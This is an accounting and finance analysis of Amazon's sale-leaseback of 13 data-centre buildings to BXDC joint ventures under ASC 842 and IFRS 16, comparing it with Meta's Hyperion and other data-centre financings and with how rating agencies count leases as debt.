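If Amazon has an option to buy the buildings back, the deal does not count as a sale under ASC 842, whatever the option's price. Deloitte's *8.7 Repurchase Agreements* explains that a buyer who may have to return an asset cannot freely use it or count on its future benefits. The standard makes an exception if the seller would pay the market price at the time of repurchase and the buyer could readily find a substantially identical replacement. Real estate never meets the second condition, because no two buildings stand on the same piece of land. BDO's *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842* reaches the same conclusion.

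Deloitte gives the example of a developer that owns four matching office buildings on one street. It sells the one it occupies, rents it back for 15 years and keeps an option to repurchase it at the market price. The deal does not count as a sale in the accounts, even though the other three buildings are nearly identical. Amazon therefore could not justify a repurchase option by arguing that its data-centre shells are much alike.

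Neither Amazon nor BXDC has disclosed a repurchase option, and companies that want sale treatment usually avoid one. Some weaker rights could still cause trouble:

- **A right of first offer or first refusal.** A right of first refusal would let Amazon buy the buildings if BXDC received a genuine outside offer. Deloitte advises checking whether either right works like a purchase option in practice. The risk is probably small if BXDC alone decides whether to sell.
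- **An option that depends on an event.** Amazon might be allowed to buy a building if, for example, BXDC defaulted on the mortgage. If Amazon could bring about the event by itself, accountants would generally treat the right as an ordinary repurchase option.
- **A right for BXDC to sell the buildings back to Amazon.** This would turn the deal into a loan if the price were at least what BXDC paid and more than the buildings' expected market value.
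- **A right to buy out BXDC's stake.** Joint-venture agreements often let one owner buy out the other. These two ventures will own little besides the buildings, so an auditor might treat an option on BXDC's shares as an option on the property.

### Why the renewals decide the lease test

A sale also fails if the leaseback is a finance lease, which accountants treat much like buying on credit. Amazon would then be selling the buildings and, for accounting purposes, immediately buying them again. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five criteria, the last four of which appear in Journal of Accountancy's *Accounting for sale and leaseback transactions*:

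- The tenant owns the property when the lease ends.
- The tenant has a purchase option that it is reasonably certain to use.
- The lease covers a major part of the property's remaining economic life.
- The present value of the rent, plus any residual value the tenant guarantees, is at least substantially all of the property's market value.
- The property is so specialised that the landlord will have no other use for it.

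Older rules set limits at 75% of the property's life and 90% of its value. ASC 842 no longer treats these figures as strict limits, according to *Implementing the Leases Standard*, a guide on the website of the REIT association Nareit. Companies may still use them as a reasonable approach, and commonly do. An example in Deloitte's *10.4 Recognition and Measurement* treats rent worth 90.26% of an asset's value as substantially all of that value.

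The following table applies the two thresholds to the Amazon leases. The assumptions are a 40-year life and a $5.0 billion market value for the buildings, first-year rent of $350 million, 2.75% rent rises that continue through any renewals, and a 5% discount rate for the rent.

| Lease term | Share of the buildings' life | Present value of the rent ($ billion) | Share of the buildings' value | Likely result |
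|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 30% | 3.56 | 71% | Operating lease, so a sale is possible |
| 22 years (one renewal) | 55% | 5.90 | 118% | Finance lease, so the sale fails |
| 32 years (both renewals) | 80% | 7.78 | 156% | Finance lease, so the sale fails |

The rent can be worth more than the buildings because the table discounts it at Amazon's borrowing cost, which is lower than the return property investors require. The 12-year result does not depend much on the exact discount rate, which would have to fall to about 1.3% before the present value of 12 years of rent reached 90% of the price.

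A single renewal is enough to fail the value test, even though 22 years is well under 75% of the buildings' life. The lease might fail even with the rent reset to the market level in year 13. If accountants assumed that the market rent would still be $350 million a year and stay flat for the ten-year renewal, the rent over 22 years would be worth about $5.1 billion, still more than the price.

Accountants count a renewal option as part of the lease term only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to use it. They judge this by the tenant's economic incentives to stay, such as a low renewal rent, costly improvements to the building or the expense of moving out. BXDC has told investors that hyperscalers renew more than 90% of their leases and spend heavily on equipment that ties them to a building. To treat the deal as a sale, Amazon has to conclude that it is not reasonably certain to renew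 even once.

Amazon could make a fair case that it is not reasonably certain to renew the leases. The decision is more than a decade away, Amazon will have replaced its first servers by then, and it cannot know what kind of buildings its later machines will need. The case would be weaker if the leases fixed the renewal rent well below the likely rent for similar buildings. That would make the deal cheaper for Amazon, but could prevent it from accounting for the deal as a sale.

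Renewal options alone are less of a problem. Deloitte thinks that options covering a building's whole economic life do not automatically stop a deal from counting as a sale, whether the rents are fixed or set by the market. The companies would still have to consider how likely Amazon is to use the options and whether the buyer controls the buildings.

#### Differences between individual buildings

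The 12-year term is an average, and some leases may be longer. On the assumptions above, a 14-year lease would pass, with rent worth 81% of the building's value. A 16-year lease, at 91%, would probably fail. If the initial terms vary that much, Amazon could end up accounting for some buildings as sold and others as unsold.

Accountants also have to assess land separately from the building on it, unless doing so would make an insignificant difference. Land lasts indefinitely, so the land lease could be an operating lease even if the building lease is a finance lease. If a single title covers both, Deloitte considers two treatments acceptable. The seller can treat the whole sale as failed, or it may be able to record a sale of the land alone.

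The specialisation test is harder to judge from outside. Microsoft or Google could use a powered shell, which suggests the buildings would pass. But if Amazon kept the power contracts, or could veto a new tenant, BXDC might have few practical uses for an empty building surrounded by Amazon's campus. An auditor would probably check how the agreements deal with both points.

A residual value guarantee would also count towards the value test. If Amazon guaranteed about $1.7 billion of the buildings' value in year 12, the guarantee would be worth $0.94 billion today and bring the total to 90% of the price.

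#### When buyer and seller disagree

BXDC has to apply the same tests but may reach a different answer from Amazon. Deloitte gives the example of communications towers sold for $9 million and rented back for $2 million a year over five years. The seller discounts the rent at 9% and finds that its present value is about 86% of the towers' value, so it records a sale. The buyer discounts the rent at 7.35% and gets just over 90%, so it records a loan.

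BXDC's discount rate is probably higher than Amazon's. If BXDC expected the buildings to keep their value, the return built into the lease would be about 8%. At that rate, the present value of the rent is only 60% of the price. BXDC also describes the deal as an acquisition, so it presumably expects to record the buildings as its property. This is only weak evidence of how Amazon will account for the deal, since the two companies may judge the lease renewals differently.

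### Who consolidates the joint ventures

Amazon must keep the buildings in its accounts if it has to consolidate the joint ventures that own them, even if the leases pass every test. Consolidating a company means adding all its assets and debts to one's own, even when other shareholders own part of it.

Under ASC 810, the majority owner of an ordinary company normally consolidates it. secwatch.observer describes BXDC's 75.1% as a controlling interest, which suggests that BXDC would consolidate the venture. Different rules apply to a variable interest entity, which is broadly a company that has too little equity to finance itself or whose shareholders lack the usual power to run it. The party that directs the activities that most affect such a company's results consolidates it, provided that party also stands to gain or lose significantly from those results.

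The equity should be sufficient, since the owners are to provide half of the $5.0 billion. The division of power is less certain. Amazon will run the buildings day to day as their tenant, but the landlord's results depend more on decisions about when to refinance, sell or find another tenant. If BXDC makes those decisions, it should consolidate the ventures under either set of rules.

A veto for Amazon over selling a campus or taking on more debt would probably not change this, because accountants regard such vetoes as ordinary protection for a minority owner. But a say over yearly budgets or the choice of manager could stop BXDC from consolidating the ventures, although that alone would not require Amazon to consolidate them.

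If Amazon had to consolidate the companies it rents from, it would keep the buildings on its balance sheet and add the entire $2.5 billion of mortgages. BXDC's $1.88 billion would appear as outside investors' equity in Amazon's subsidiaries. Amazon would record no gain on the sale. The lease would disappear from the combined accounts, because Amazon would be paying rent to companies within its own group.

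#### How Amazon would carry its 24.9%

Assuming BXDC consolidates the ventures, Amazon would most likely use the equity method for its stake. It would record the stake as a single asset, initially worth about $623 million. Each year it would add its share of the ventures' profit to that value and subtract the cash they paid it.

In the first year, the ventures might earn about $146 million, assuming a 5.5% mortgage rate, a 40-year building life and rent spread evenly over the lease. Amazon's share would be $36 million. It would also receive about $53 million in cash, which is more than its share of the earnings, so the recorded value of its stake would fall to about $606 million. The $36 million would be noticeable only on the line for equity-method investments, where Amazon (2026) reported a total loss of $30 million for the first half of the year.

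Amazon's share of the mortgages, about $0.62 billion, would not appear among its debts, because the equity method records only the net value of a stake, after subtracting what the venture owes.

### The balance sheet before and after

Amazon has not published the buildings' book value, so the next table uses an assumed value of $4.0 billion. The table tracks the $4.38 billion of cash that Amazon would receive if the mortgages fund half of the price, and leaves out taxes, transaction costs and Amazon's other assets and debts. The figures for the failed sale are based on the assumption that Amazon records only the cash as a loan and does not show its joint-venture stake separately.

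| $ billion | Before | Successful sale | Failed sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from the deal | 0 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Buildings | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Right-of-use asset | 0 | 3.56 | 0 |
| Stake in the joint ventures | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| **Total assets** | **4.00** | **8.56** | **8.38** |
| Lease liability | 0 | 3.56 | 0 |
| Loan from the buyer | 0 | 0 | 4.38 |
| Shareholders' equity | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

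If the deal qualifies as a sale for accounting purposes, Amazon removes $4.0 billion of buildings from its balance sheet but adds a right-of-use asset almost as large, which represents its right to occupy them for 12 years. Its liabilities rise by $3.56 billion. They would rise by $4.38 billion if the deal did not qualify, or if Amazon had raised the same cash with an ordinary bond, so sale treatment keeps only about $0.8 billion of liabilities off the balance sheet.

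Amazon can still avoid most of the obligations that stay off its balance sheet. If the 2.75% rises continue, the rent for the first renewal has a present value of about $2.3 billion, and the rent for both renewals about $4.2 billion. Amazon would record that rent only once it became reasonably certain to renew. If it waited until the end of year 12 to decide, the first renewal would then add about $4.2 billion to its lease liabilities.

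The changes are small relative to Amazon's size. At the end of June, Amazon had $446.0 billion of property and equipment and $94.3 billion of long-term lease liabilities. The new lease would increase those liabilities by a little under 4%. Amazon reports leases on a separate line from long-term debt, so the lease would not change that debt, which had almost doubled in six months to $128.9 billion.

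#### If the price differs from market value

The table treats $5.0 billion as the market value of the buildings. In a sale and leaseback, a seller could inflate its gain by agreeing to a higher rent in return for a higher price. ASC 842 therefore requires companies to treat any excess over market value as a loan. In the standard's example, a seller gets $2.0 million for land worth $1.4 million that was on its books at $1.0 million. It records a gain of $0.4 million and a loan of $0.6 million, and part of each year's rent repays the loan.

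The price of $7.7 million per MW looks high for bare shells, which could affect how Amazon accounts for the deal. If the buildings were worth only $4.5 billion, Amazon would record a gain of $0.5 billion instead of $1 billion and treat the other $0.5 billion as a loan. Its total liabilities would stay at $3.56 billion, but about $56 million of each year's rent would count as loan repayments.

However, Amazon may not have to make this adjustment. Deloitte notes that it does not apply to leases between related parties, and US rules count a company and its equity-method investments as related. Amazon would be renting from two joint ventures in which it holds equity-method stakes. If the exemption applies, Amazon would record the deal on the contract's terms and disclose the relationship.

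Amazon would have to record a loss immediately if the data centres' book value were above $5.0 billion. According to Deloitte, a company that sells several properties together must also recognise a loss on any property worth less than its book value, and cannot offset that loss against the gain on the others. Amazon could therefore report a gain on the portfolio and still have to write down one or two of the 13 buildings.

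#### A failed sale can succeed later

A deal that does not qualify as a sale at the start can become one later. In the standard's example, a seller receives $2.0 million for an asset, rents it for eight years and can repurchase it for a fixed $800,000 at the end of year five. The seller keeps the asset on its books and records a $2.0 million loan. When the option expires unused, it removes both and treats the last three years as an ordinary lease. Its gain is only $648 because the rules set the interest rate so that the loan and the asset have almost the same value by then.

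If Amazon has a repurchase option that lasts only a few years, its buildings could likewise stay on the balance sheet at first and leave it later.

### Profit after the sale

A successful sale would give Amazon a pre-tax gain of $1.0 billion if the book value is $4.0 billion. That would be about 3.6% of its third-quarter operating income of $28.1 billion. Amazon would record the whole gain when the sale closed, because under US rules a seller cannot spread it over the lease. The $1.0 billion figure assumes that Amazon can also count the gain on the 24.9% it keeps, as ASC 610-20 allows when a seller gives up control in return for a minority stake. Without that part, the gain would be about $0.75 billion.

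Amazon's yearly expense would then rise, because it would deduct rent instead of depreciation. Depreciation would have been $100 million a year if Amazon spread the $4.0 billion evenly over 40 years. The rent expense would be $408 million every year, because a tenant with an operating lease spreads the total rent, including fixed rises, evenly over the lease. Amazon's payments would grow from $350 million in the first year to $472 million in the last.

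The table below compares the first full year's costs of the deal with those of keeping the buildings and borrowing $4.38 billion through a 5% bond. It leaves out the gain, taxes and whatever Amazon earns on the cash.

| Cost in the first full year ($ million) | Bond | Successful sale | Failed sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rent | 0 | 408 | 0 |
| Interest | 219 | 0 | 312 |
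| Less: share of the joint ventures' profit | 0 | −36 | 0 |
| **Total cost before tax** | **319** | **372** | **412** |
| Part that reduces operating income | 100 | 408 | 100 |

A successful sale would reduce annual operating income by $308 million, or about 0.4% of AWS's annualised third-quarter figure, compared with keeping the buildings. The extra expense would offset the $1.0 billion gain after a little over three years. Issuing a bond instead would leave operating income unchanged, because companies report interest further down the income statement. The sale would therefore raise operating income in the quarter it closes, if Amazon includes the gain there, and reduce it in every quarter afterwards.

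The failed sale costs more than the bond because an accounting rule raises its interest rate. The calculation assumes that the sale failed because of a repurchase option lasting until year 12. At 5% interest, Amazon's rent payments would reduce the loan to about $1.5 billion by then, while the buildings would still be on its books at $2.8 billion. Handing them over would produce a $1.3 billion loss. ASC 842 requires a seller to avoid such a loss by raising the interest rate, in this case to about 7.1%. If the renewals had caused the failure, the payments would run for longer and the rate would be different.

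### Free cash flow

A successful sale would improve Amazon's free cash flow, because Amazon measures its purchases of property and equipment "net of proceeds from sales and incentives". But Amazon might not be able to count the whole $4.38 billion. About $0.62 billion corresponds to the mortgages on the quarter of the buildings that Amazon is keeping. If Amazon classified that part as a payout from the joint ventures instead of sale proceeds, the improvement would be about $3.76 billion. Either amount is small compared with the recent change in free cash flow, as the twelve-month outflow grew from $7.6 billion in June to $42.4 billion in September.

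The rent would then lower free cash flow by $350 million in the first year and by more each year after that. Over 12 years, Amazon would pay $4.9 billion in rent and receive about $0.8 billion from the joint ventures, assuming a 5.5% mortgage with no repayments. Including the $4.38 billion received at the start, Amazon would receive about $0.3 billion more than it paid.

A bond would look worse by this measure, which counts interest (about $2.6 billion over 12 years at 5%) but not borrowing or repayment. The sale's apparent advantage of nearly $3 billion is misleading because the two options would leave Amazon with different assets and debts. With a bond, Amazon would still own all of the buildings in year 12 and would have to repay $4.38 billion. With the sale, it would own a quarter of the joint ventures, which would have to repay $2.5 billion of their own debt.

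If the deal were accounted for as a failed sale, it would not improve free cash flow at closing. In later years, the interest part of each rent payment would reduce free cash flow, but the part that repaid the loan would not.

Amazon pays no cash when it records its right to use the buildings, so the right does not affect free cash flow. Amazon lists such assets separately and acquired $24.9 billion of them under operating leases in the twelve months to June. The 13 buildings would add about a seventh of that amount. Someone tracking only Amazon's capital expenditure would see the sale as a reduction in spending on data centres, even though Amazon would still be using the same buildings.

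### The same deal under international rules

Amazon reports under US standards, but many companies elsewhere use IFRS 16, the international standard on leases. Like the US rules, it treats a deal as a sale only if control passes to the buyer. Otherwise, the seller records a loan, as KPMG's *Sale and leaseback* (2023) explains. A repurchase option can prevent sale treatment under both sets of rules, but IFRS 16 makes no exception for options at market price.

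IFRS 16 does not divide a tenant's leases into operating and finance leases, so it has no rule that a finance lease prevents a deal from being treated as a sale. A renewal option that Amazon was reasonably certain to use would not automatically make the deal a loan for accounting purposes, although it could still affect the judgement about whether control of the data centres had passed to the buyer.

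Under IFRS 16, a seller recognises a gain only on the rights it gives up, according to Deloitte. With a 12-year lease, Amazon would keep rights worth 71% of the buildings' value and give up 29%, so its gain would be about $0.29 billion instead of $1.0 billion. The lease liability would still be $3.56 billion, but the right-of-use asset would be only $2.85 billion, because Amazon would base it on the buildings' old book value.

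Amazon's later reported profits would also change. In the first year, it would record about $237 million of depreciation and $178 million of interest instead of $408 million of rent expense. The total is similar, but only the depreciation would reduce operating income. The other $172 million of that year's rent payment, after interest, would count as repaying the lease liability, and Amazon's definition of free cash flow would exclude that repayment.

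## Other data-centre financing deals and the debate over what counts as debt

If accountants treat the Amazon deal as a sale, Amazon will still record a lease liability equal to about 71% of the buildings' value. In a much larger deal a year earlier, Meta arranged to record a smaller share of a data centre's value, even though it promised to cover much of any fall in that value.

Deals of this kind differ mainly in who owns the asset, how long the user must pay for it, who loses money if its value falls, and where the user reports what it owes.

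### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta is building Hyperion, an AI data-centre campus, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%, according to Meta (2025), and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. That sum covers the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion at the start, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture.

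Most of the money comes from bonds. A company called Beignet Investor raised $27.3 billion of debt for the project, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Blue Owl's 80% share of the development costs is $21.6 billion. Most of the other $5.7 billion presumably covers interest until Meta's rent begins in 2029, since the bonds pay 6.58%, or about $1.8 billion a year. Fortune (2025) reported that the asset manager PIMCO bought part of the debt and that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of it.

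Meta has committed to rent the campus for only four years, with options to extend to 20. Leases to hyperscalers usually run for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. The first four years of rent come to about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year, which is far too little to repay the bonds. If Beignet repays them in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, it will still owe about $24 billion when the first leases end in 2033.

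Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee. The guaranteed sum starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If it had fallen to $26 billion by 2033 and the campus were then worth $18 billion, Meta would have to pay the $8 billion difference to leave. The payment and the campus together would be worth enough to repay the bonds. If the campus were worth $30 billion, Meta could leave without paying anything.

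The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years. The pseudonymous blogger findvalue23, in *META & Blue Owl JV*, describes the leases as five four-year periods, so the guarantee should cover all four of Meta's renewal decisions. Beignet should have repaid the bonds by year 20.

Meta also carries much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, it must pay rent even if the buildings are late, in return for credits against later payments, and must cover any costs above 105% of the budget.

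These commitments look much smaller in Meta's accounts. Meta treats the contracts as operating leases and does not consolidate the venture. At the end of 2025 it had recorded no liability for the guarantee, because it did not consider a payment probable. Discounted at 5%, the first four years of rent will be worth about $10.9 billion when the leases begin, or 40% of the development cost. IFR reports that Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but found it "especially challenging" to judge whether Meta should consolidate the venture.

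### Developers, chip funds and computing ventures

A hyperscaler can also rent from a developer that builds and owns the data centre, as in Hut 8's 15-year lease in Texas. Hut 8 and its lenders bear any fall in the building's value after the lease ends, but the tenant is committed for nearly four times as long as Meta is at Hyperion.

Long leases are risky for a tenant whose own customers sign shorter contracts. By November 2025, Oracle had signed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for terms of 15 to 19 years, according to TechRadar. The figure reached $260 billion by August 2026, nearly seven times the lease liabilities on Oracle's balance sheet, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026). Oracle warns investors that its leases may not match its customers' contracts, so it could owe rent on data centres that nobody is paying it to use.

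Some developers rent to smaller companies whose promise to pay would not satisfy a lender. Sean (2026) reports in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* that Alphabet has guaranteed $48.0 billion of such companies' data-centre rent, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and has promised another $27.7 billion of guarantees. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space.

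Investors finance chips separately from buildings. In January 2026 Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the investment firm Valor, arranged to buy $5.4 billion of computing equipment and lease it to Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Funds managed by Apollo, another investment firm, led $3.5 billion of the financing.

Investors need much higher rents on chips than on buildings because chips lose their value quickly. If $100 million of chips were worthless after five years, an investor would need about $25 million a year to earn 8%, compared with the $7 million a year that BXDC accepts on each $100 million of buildings. A five-year lease would also cover most of the chips' useful life, so the tenant would probably have to report it as a finance lease.

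If customers of Google and Blackstone's May 2026 computing venture buy computing instead of renting particular buildings or machines, they would usually have service contracts, which they would report as purchase commitments rather than leases. The venture's owners and lenders would bear any fall in the equipment's value, unless customers had signed contracts long enough to pay for it.

| Deal | Who owns the asset | How long the user is bound | Who bears a fall in value | Where the user reports the obligation |
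|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's 13 buildings | Joint ventures owned 75.1% by BXDC and 24.9% by Amazon | 12 years on average | BXDC and Amazon, then the mortgage lenders | On the balance sheet from closing, as a lease liability or a loan |
| Meta's Hyperion campus | Joint venture owned 80% by Blue Owl's funds and 20% by Meta | 4 years, renewable up to 20 | Mainly Meta for the first 16 years, through its guarantee | In a footnote until 2029, then as a liability for four years' rent |
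| Hut 8's Texas lease | Hut 8 | 15 years | Hut 8 and its lenders | In a footnote until handover, then as a lease liability |
| Valor's equipment for xAI | Valor's fund | Probably about 5 years | The fund and its lenders | Probably as a finance lease |
| Google and Blackstone's venture | The venture | The length of each customer's contract | The venture's owners and lenders | Probably as a purchase commitment |

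The last two rows are partly inferred, because they assume a typical chip lease and a typical service contract for the computing.

### How the rating agencies count leases and guarantees

Credit-rating agencies make their own estimates of a company's debt, and their ratings affect how much it pays to borrow. The agencies disagree about the obligations in deals like Hyperion.

Moody's counts the liability for leases that have begun as part of a company's debt, and the rent as interest. It leaves out signed leases that have not begun. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), however, two Moody's accounting analysts, Gonzales and Drake, advise investors to look at those leases.

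The analysts are more critical of how US rules treat renewals and guarantees. They take the "reasonably certain" test for renewals to mean a probability above 70%. A company records a payment under a residual value guarantee only if the payment is "probable". Suppose Meta sees a 60% chance of renewing the Hyperion leases and a 40% chance of leaving. Neither outcome is likely enough to record, so Meta's accounts would show nothing for the years after 2033. Yet Meta will have to either pay more rent or leave, and leaving could trigger the guarantee.

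Moody's may count more debt than a company reports if it expects a lease renewal or a guarantee payment that the accounts leave out. Gonzales told IFR that the accounting for Hyperion was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

Standard and Poor's (S&P) was more lenient about Hyperion in October 2025, when Beignet hired it to analyse the deal. It said the campus's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to count the venture's debt as Meta's, but it did not do so because Meta had enough freedom to leave. It also added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal put the campus's value well above the guaranteed sum. That reasoning is weakest in a slump, when the campus's appraised value could fall and Meta would have more reason to leave.

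S&P has since become stricter in another respect. It is the only one of the three agencies that counts leases before they begin, if it considers them similar to debt, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis that 鲍 reports. It also adjusts hyperscalers' debt for other debt-like obligations and judges guarantees case by case, according to FI Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*.

Like Moody's, Fitch does not count leases as debt before they begin. In most industries, it also treats rent on operating leases as a running cost rather than debt.

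For the Amazon deal, Moody's and S&P would probably add about $3.6 billion to Amazon's debt when the lease begins, and Fitch might add nothing. If Moody's expected Amazon to renew once, it could also add the rent for those ten years, which would bring the total to about $5.9 billion if the 2.75% increases continued. That would be under 5% of the $128.9 billion in long-term debt Amazon had in June.

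### Lease and purchase commitments across the industry

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet begun, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), which adds up the figures in the companies' latest filings. Gonzales and Drake put the total for the same five companies at $231 billion at the end of 2024 and $662 billion at the end of 2025, so it has nearly doubled in 2026.

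A lease begins when the landlord hands over the building, which may be years after the tenant signs. Until then, the tenant reports the promised rent in a footnote. Microsoft has signed leases that start as late as its 2034 financial year, and Meta has signed some that start as late as 2036.

A few very large deals account for much of the growth. Microsoft signed $130 billion of data-centre leases in one quarter, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026). Meta signed about $68 billion of leases in July 2026, with terms of 18 to 20 years, BTW Media reports. Those leases are far longer than Hyperion's, so Meta has not switched entirely to short leases with guarantees.

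Purchase commitments are contracts to buy things such as servers, electricity or cloud computing. The table below lists them separately from leases. Most of the figures come from Sean's *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026) and are for 30 September 2026. The combined lease figure for Microsoft and Oracle is the $1.3 trillion minus the other three companies' leases.

| Company | Leases signed but not begun ($ billion) | Purchase commitments ($ billion) | What the purchase figure covers |
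|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 130.5 | 802.1 | Contracts with more than a year to run, at the maximum amount where price or volume can vary |
| Amazon | 164.9 | 254.4 | $159.6 billion of property and equipment, and $94.8 billion of energy, digital content and software, at the minimum amount |
| Meta | 355.7 | 454.5 | Contracts it cannot cancel, at the minimum amount |
| Microsoft and Oracle | About 653 | No comparable total | Microsoft publishes no figure |
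| **Total** | **About 1,304** | **Not comparable** | |

Adding up the purchase column would be misleading, because Alphabet counts the maximum it might have to pay under variable contracts, while Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Alphabet also gives a broader figure of $924.4 billion that includes open purchase orders.

Rent on an operating lease never appears in capital expenditure, but many purchase commitments are for equipment that will appear there when it arrives. For example, Amazon has promised to pay $63.9 billion for property and equipment in 2027, and investors already expect it to spend far more than that.

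Some widely quoted totals mix the two. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities at five US technology companies, compared with $1.35 trillion of reported debt, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. 9fin, a debt-market news service, reached $2.7 trillion by also including chip makers and satellite operators.

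The lease total is also larger than the debt it will become, because companies add up the future rent without discounting it. If the leases all began in two years and the $1.3 trillion were paid in equal yearly amounts over 15 years, it would be worth about $820 billion today at a 5% discount rate.

The Amazon deal will probably never appear in Amazon's total of leases that have not begun, though it would add about 3% if it did. The buildings are already finished, so the leases can begin on the day the sale closes, and the companies expect to close before Amazon's next balance-sheet date.

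### Whether the deals hide debt

According to 鲍, Goldman's analysts argue that leaving out leases that have not begun can understate a company's debt and the cash it will need. The most common reply is that companies already disclose these leases. Meta listed $182.9 billion of leases that had not begun, separately from $237.7 billion of other contracts, in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to its March 2026 accounts. Gonzales himself has described such leases as "yet to be on the balance sheet" rather than as missing, according to Briefly's *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*.

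There is also a good reason for the delay. A tenant whose building is unfinished has received nothing, and usually owes no rent if the landlord never delivers it. Recording the full rent at signing would treat an unfinished data centre as if it were already in use.

Disclosure is a weaker defence of residual value guarantees. Meta published the $28 billion starting figure, but Gonzales and Drake point out that a company need not update its estimate of what it might have to pay until a payment is probable. Investors could therefore see the size of the guarantee every year without learning that the campus had lost half its value.

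The criticism also depends on what a company would otherwise have done. If Meta had built Hyperion with its own bonds, about $27 billion of debt would have appeared on its balance sheet. Under the joint venture, Meta pays for most of the same campus through rent and bears much of an owner's risk for 16 years. Beignet's bonds carry roughly one percentage point more interest than Meta paid on its own 20-year bonds that month, and this extra interest is partly the price of keeping the debt off Meta's accounts.

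Little of this applies to Amazon. Its leases will appear on the balance sheet almost immediately, and no report of the deal mentions a residual value guarantee. If the deal is accounted for as a sale, Amazon would report only about $0.8 billion less in liabilities than if it had raised the same cash through a bond.

The criticism about renewals does apply. BXDC cites a 90% renewal rate, well above Moody's 70% threshold, so an investor who believes that figure should expect Amazon to pay rent for at least 22 years, even though Amazon's accounts will include only 12 years of rent if the deal counts as a sale.

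Gonzales and Drake also object that a company cannot sell or pledge a building it does not own, a drawback of any lease. Amazon is giving up most of $5.0 billion of property that it could have used to raise cash in an emergency. With $446 billion of property and equipment in June, it has plenty left. A company that leased most of its data centres would have much less to sell or pledge.

#### How strong the tenants are

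Defenders also argue that the hyperscalers can afford these obligations. Their net debt averages about half of their yearly operating earnings before depreciation, compared with 1.8 times for US companies outside finance, according to Morgan Stanley figures that 鲍 reports. If data centres earned less than expected, shareholders would lose money before lenders did.

These figures describe the past better than the next few years. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) predicts negative free cash flow at all six hyperscalers it covers in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Many of the leases will begin during that period, adding rent to the companies' costs while they are short of cash.

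The tenants' creditworthiness also varies a lot. In February 2026 Moody's rated Microsoft Aaa, its highest grade, and Oracle Baa2, only two steps above junk. It gave Amazon a strong rating of A1 with a positive outlook, two steps below the AA from S&P that BXDC quotes. Amazon.com guarantees the rent on the 13 buildings, so tenant weakness is of little concern for this deal before 2038.

### Who would lose money in an AI slump

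Critics also worry that these deals spread the risk of an AI slump to people who know little about it. PIMCO and BlackRock invest largely on behalf of pension funds, insurers and people who own bond funds, so some of the savers whose money went into Hyperion have probably never heard of it. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI companies were becoming more closely tied to credit markets. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors, mostly as debt. If AI companies disappointed, losses on that debt could reach lenders well outside the technology industry.

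BXDC brings in small investors more directly. The Next Web's *Blackstone wants $1.75bn for the first AI-era data-centre REIT* (2026) describes it as the first vehicle from a major investment manager that lets both the public and institutions buy into AI-era data centres.

Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised Blackstone on different grounds in a letter to its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, on 10 June, five months before the Amazon deal (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She said that private equity firms had provided about 90% of the value of data-centre industry deals since 2022, and that most of their deals between 2022 and 2024 were leveraged buyouts, in which the acquired company ends up owing the money borrowed to buy it. She cited research that such buyouts make a company ten times more likely to go bankrupt, and warned of losses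 at lenders, lost data and interrupted services.

The Amazon deal resembles a buyout in that the joint ventures will owe the $2.5 billion of mortgages. But the ventures will do little besides own the buildings and collect rent, while Amazon will continue to run the data centres. If the ventures defaulted, the lenders could take the buildings. Commercial leases of this kind usually let a tenant stay if it pays its rent, though, so cloud customers would probably notice no change.

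Warren also accused private equity firms of raising household electricity bills by financing data centres and buying power plants. Selling finished buildings does not change how much electricity they use. She was also concerned that households might pay for power lines and plants that data centres no longer need. This is more relevant to the deal, since the sale makes it cheaper for Amazon to leave in 2038. Amazon's contracts with the utilities would determine who pays, whoever owns the buildings.

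The letter does not discuss pension savers or how tenants account for leases. It is better evidence of political concern about Blackstone's role in data centres than of a problem with sale-leasebacks.

#### Hidden debt or transferred risk

There is a partial trade-off between hidden debt and risk to outside investors. A tenant that keeps the risk that a building will lose value has an obligation much like debt. If investors take on that risk, the tenant owes less, but the investors can lose more.

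Meta keeps much of the risk at Hyperion. If it left in 2033 with a guarantee of $26 billion in place and the campus were worth only $14 billion, it would have to pay the $12 billion difference. The bondholders would probably get their money back if Meta could pay, so their main exposure is to Meta's credit. The stronger criticism is therefore that Meta's accounts leave out much of what it may have to pay.

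In the Amazon deal, more of the risk moves to investors. If the 13 buildings were worth $2.5 billion in 2038, half their original price, BXDC's shareholders would bear about $1.88 billion of the loss and Amazon about $0.62 billion. If they were worth only $1.5 billion, the mortgage lenders would lose another $1.0 billion, assuming the ventures had repaid none of the loans. Amazon could then walk away from the buildings and the debt.

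The concern about small investors therefore fits the Amazon deal better than it fits Hyperion, though BXDC's entire $2.0 billion flotation was less than a tenth of the debt that Beignet raised.

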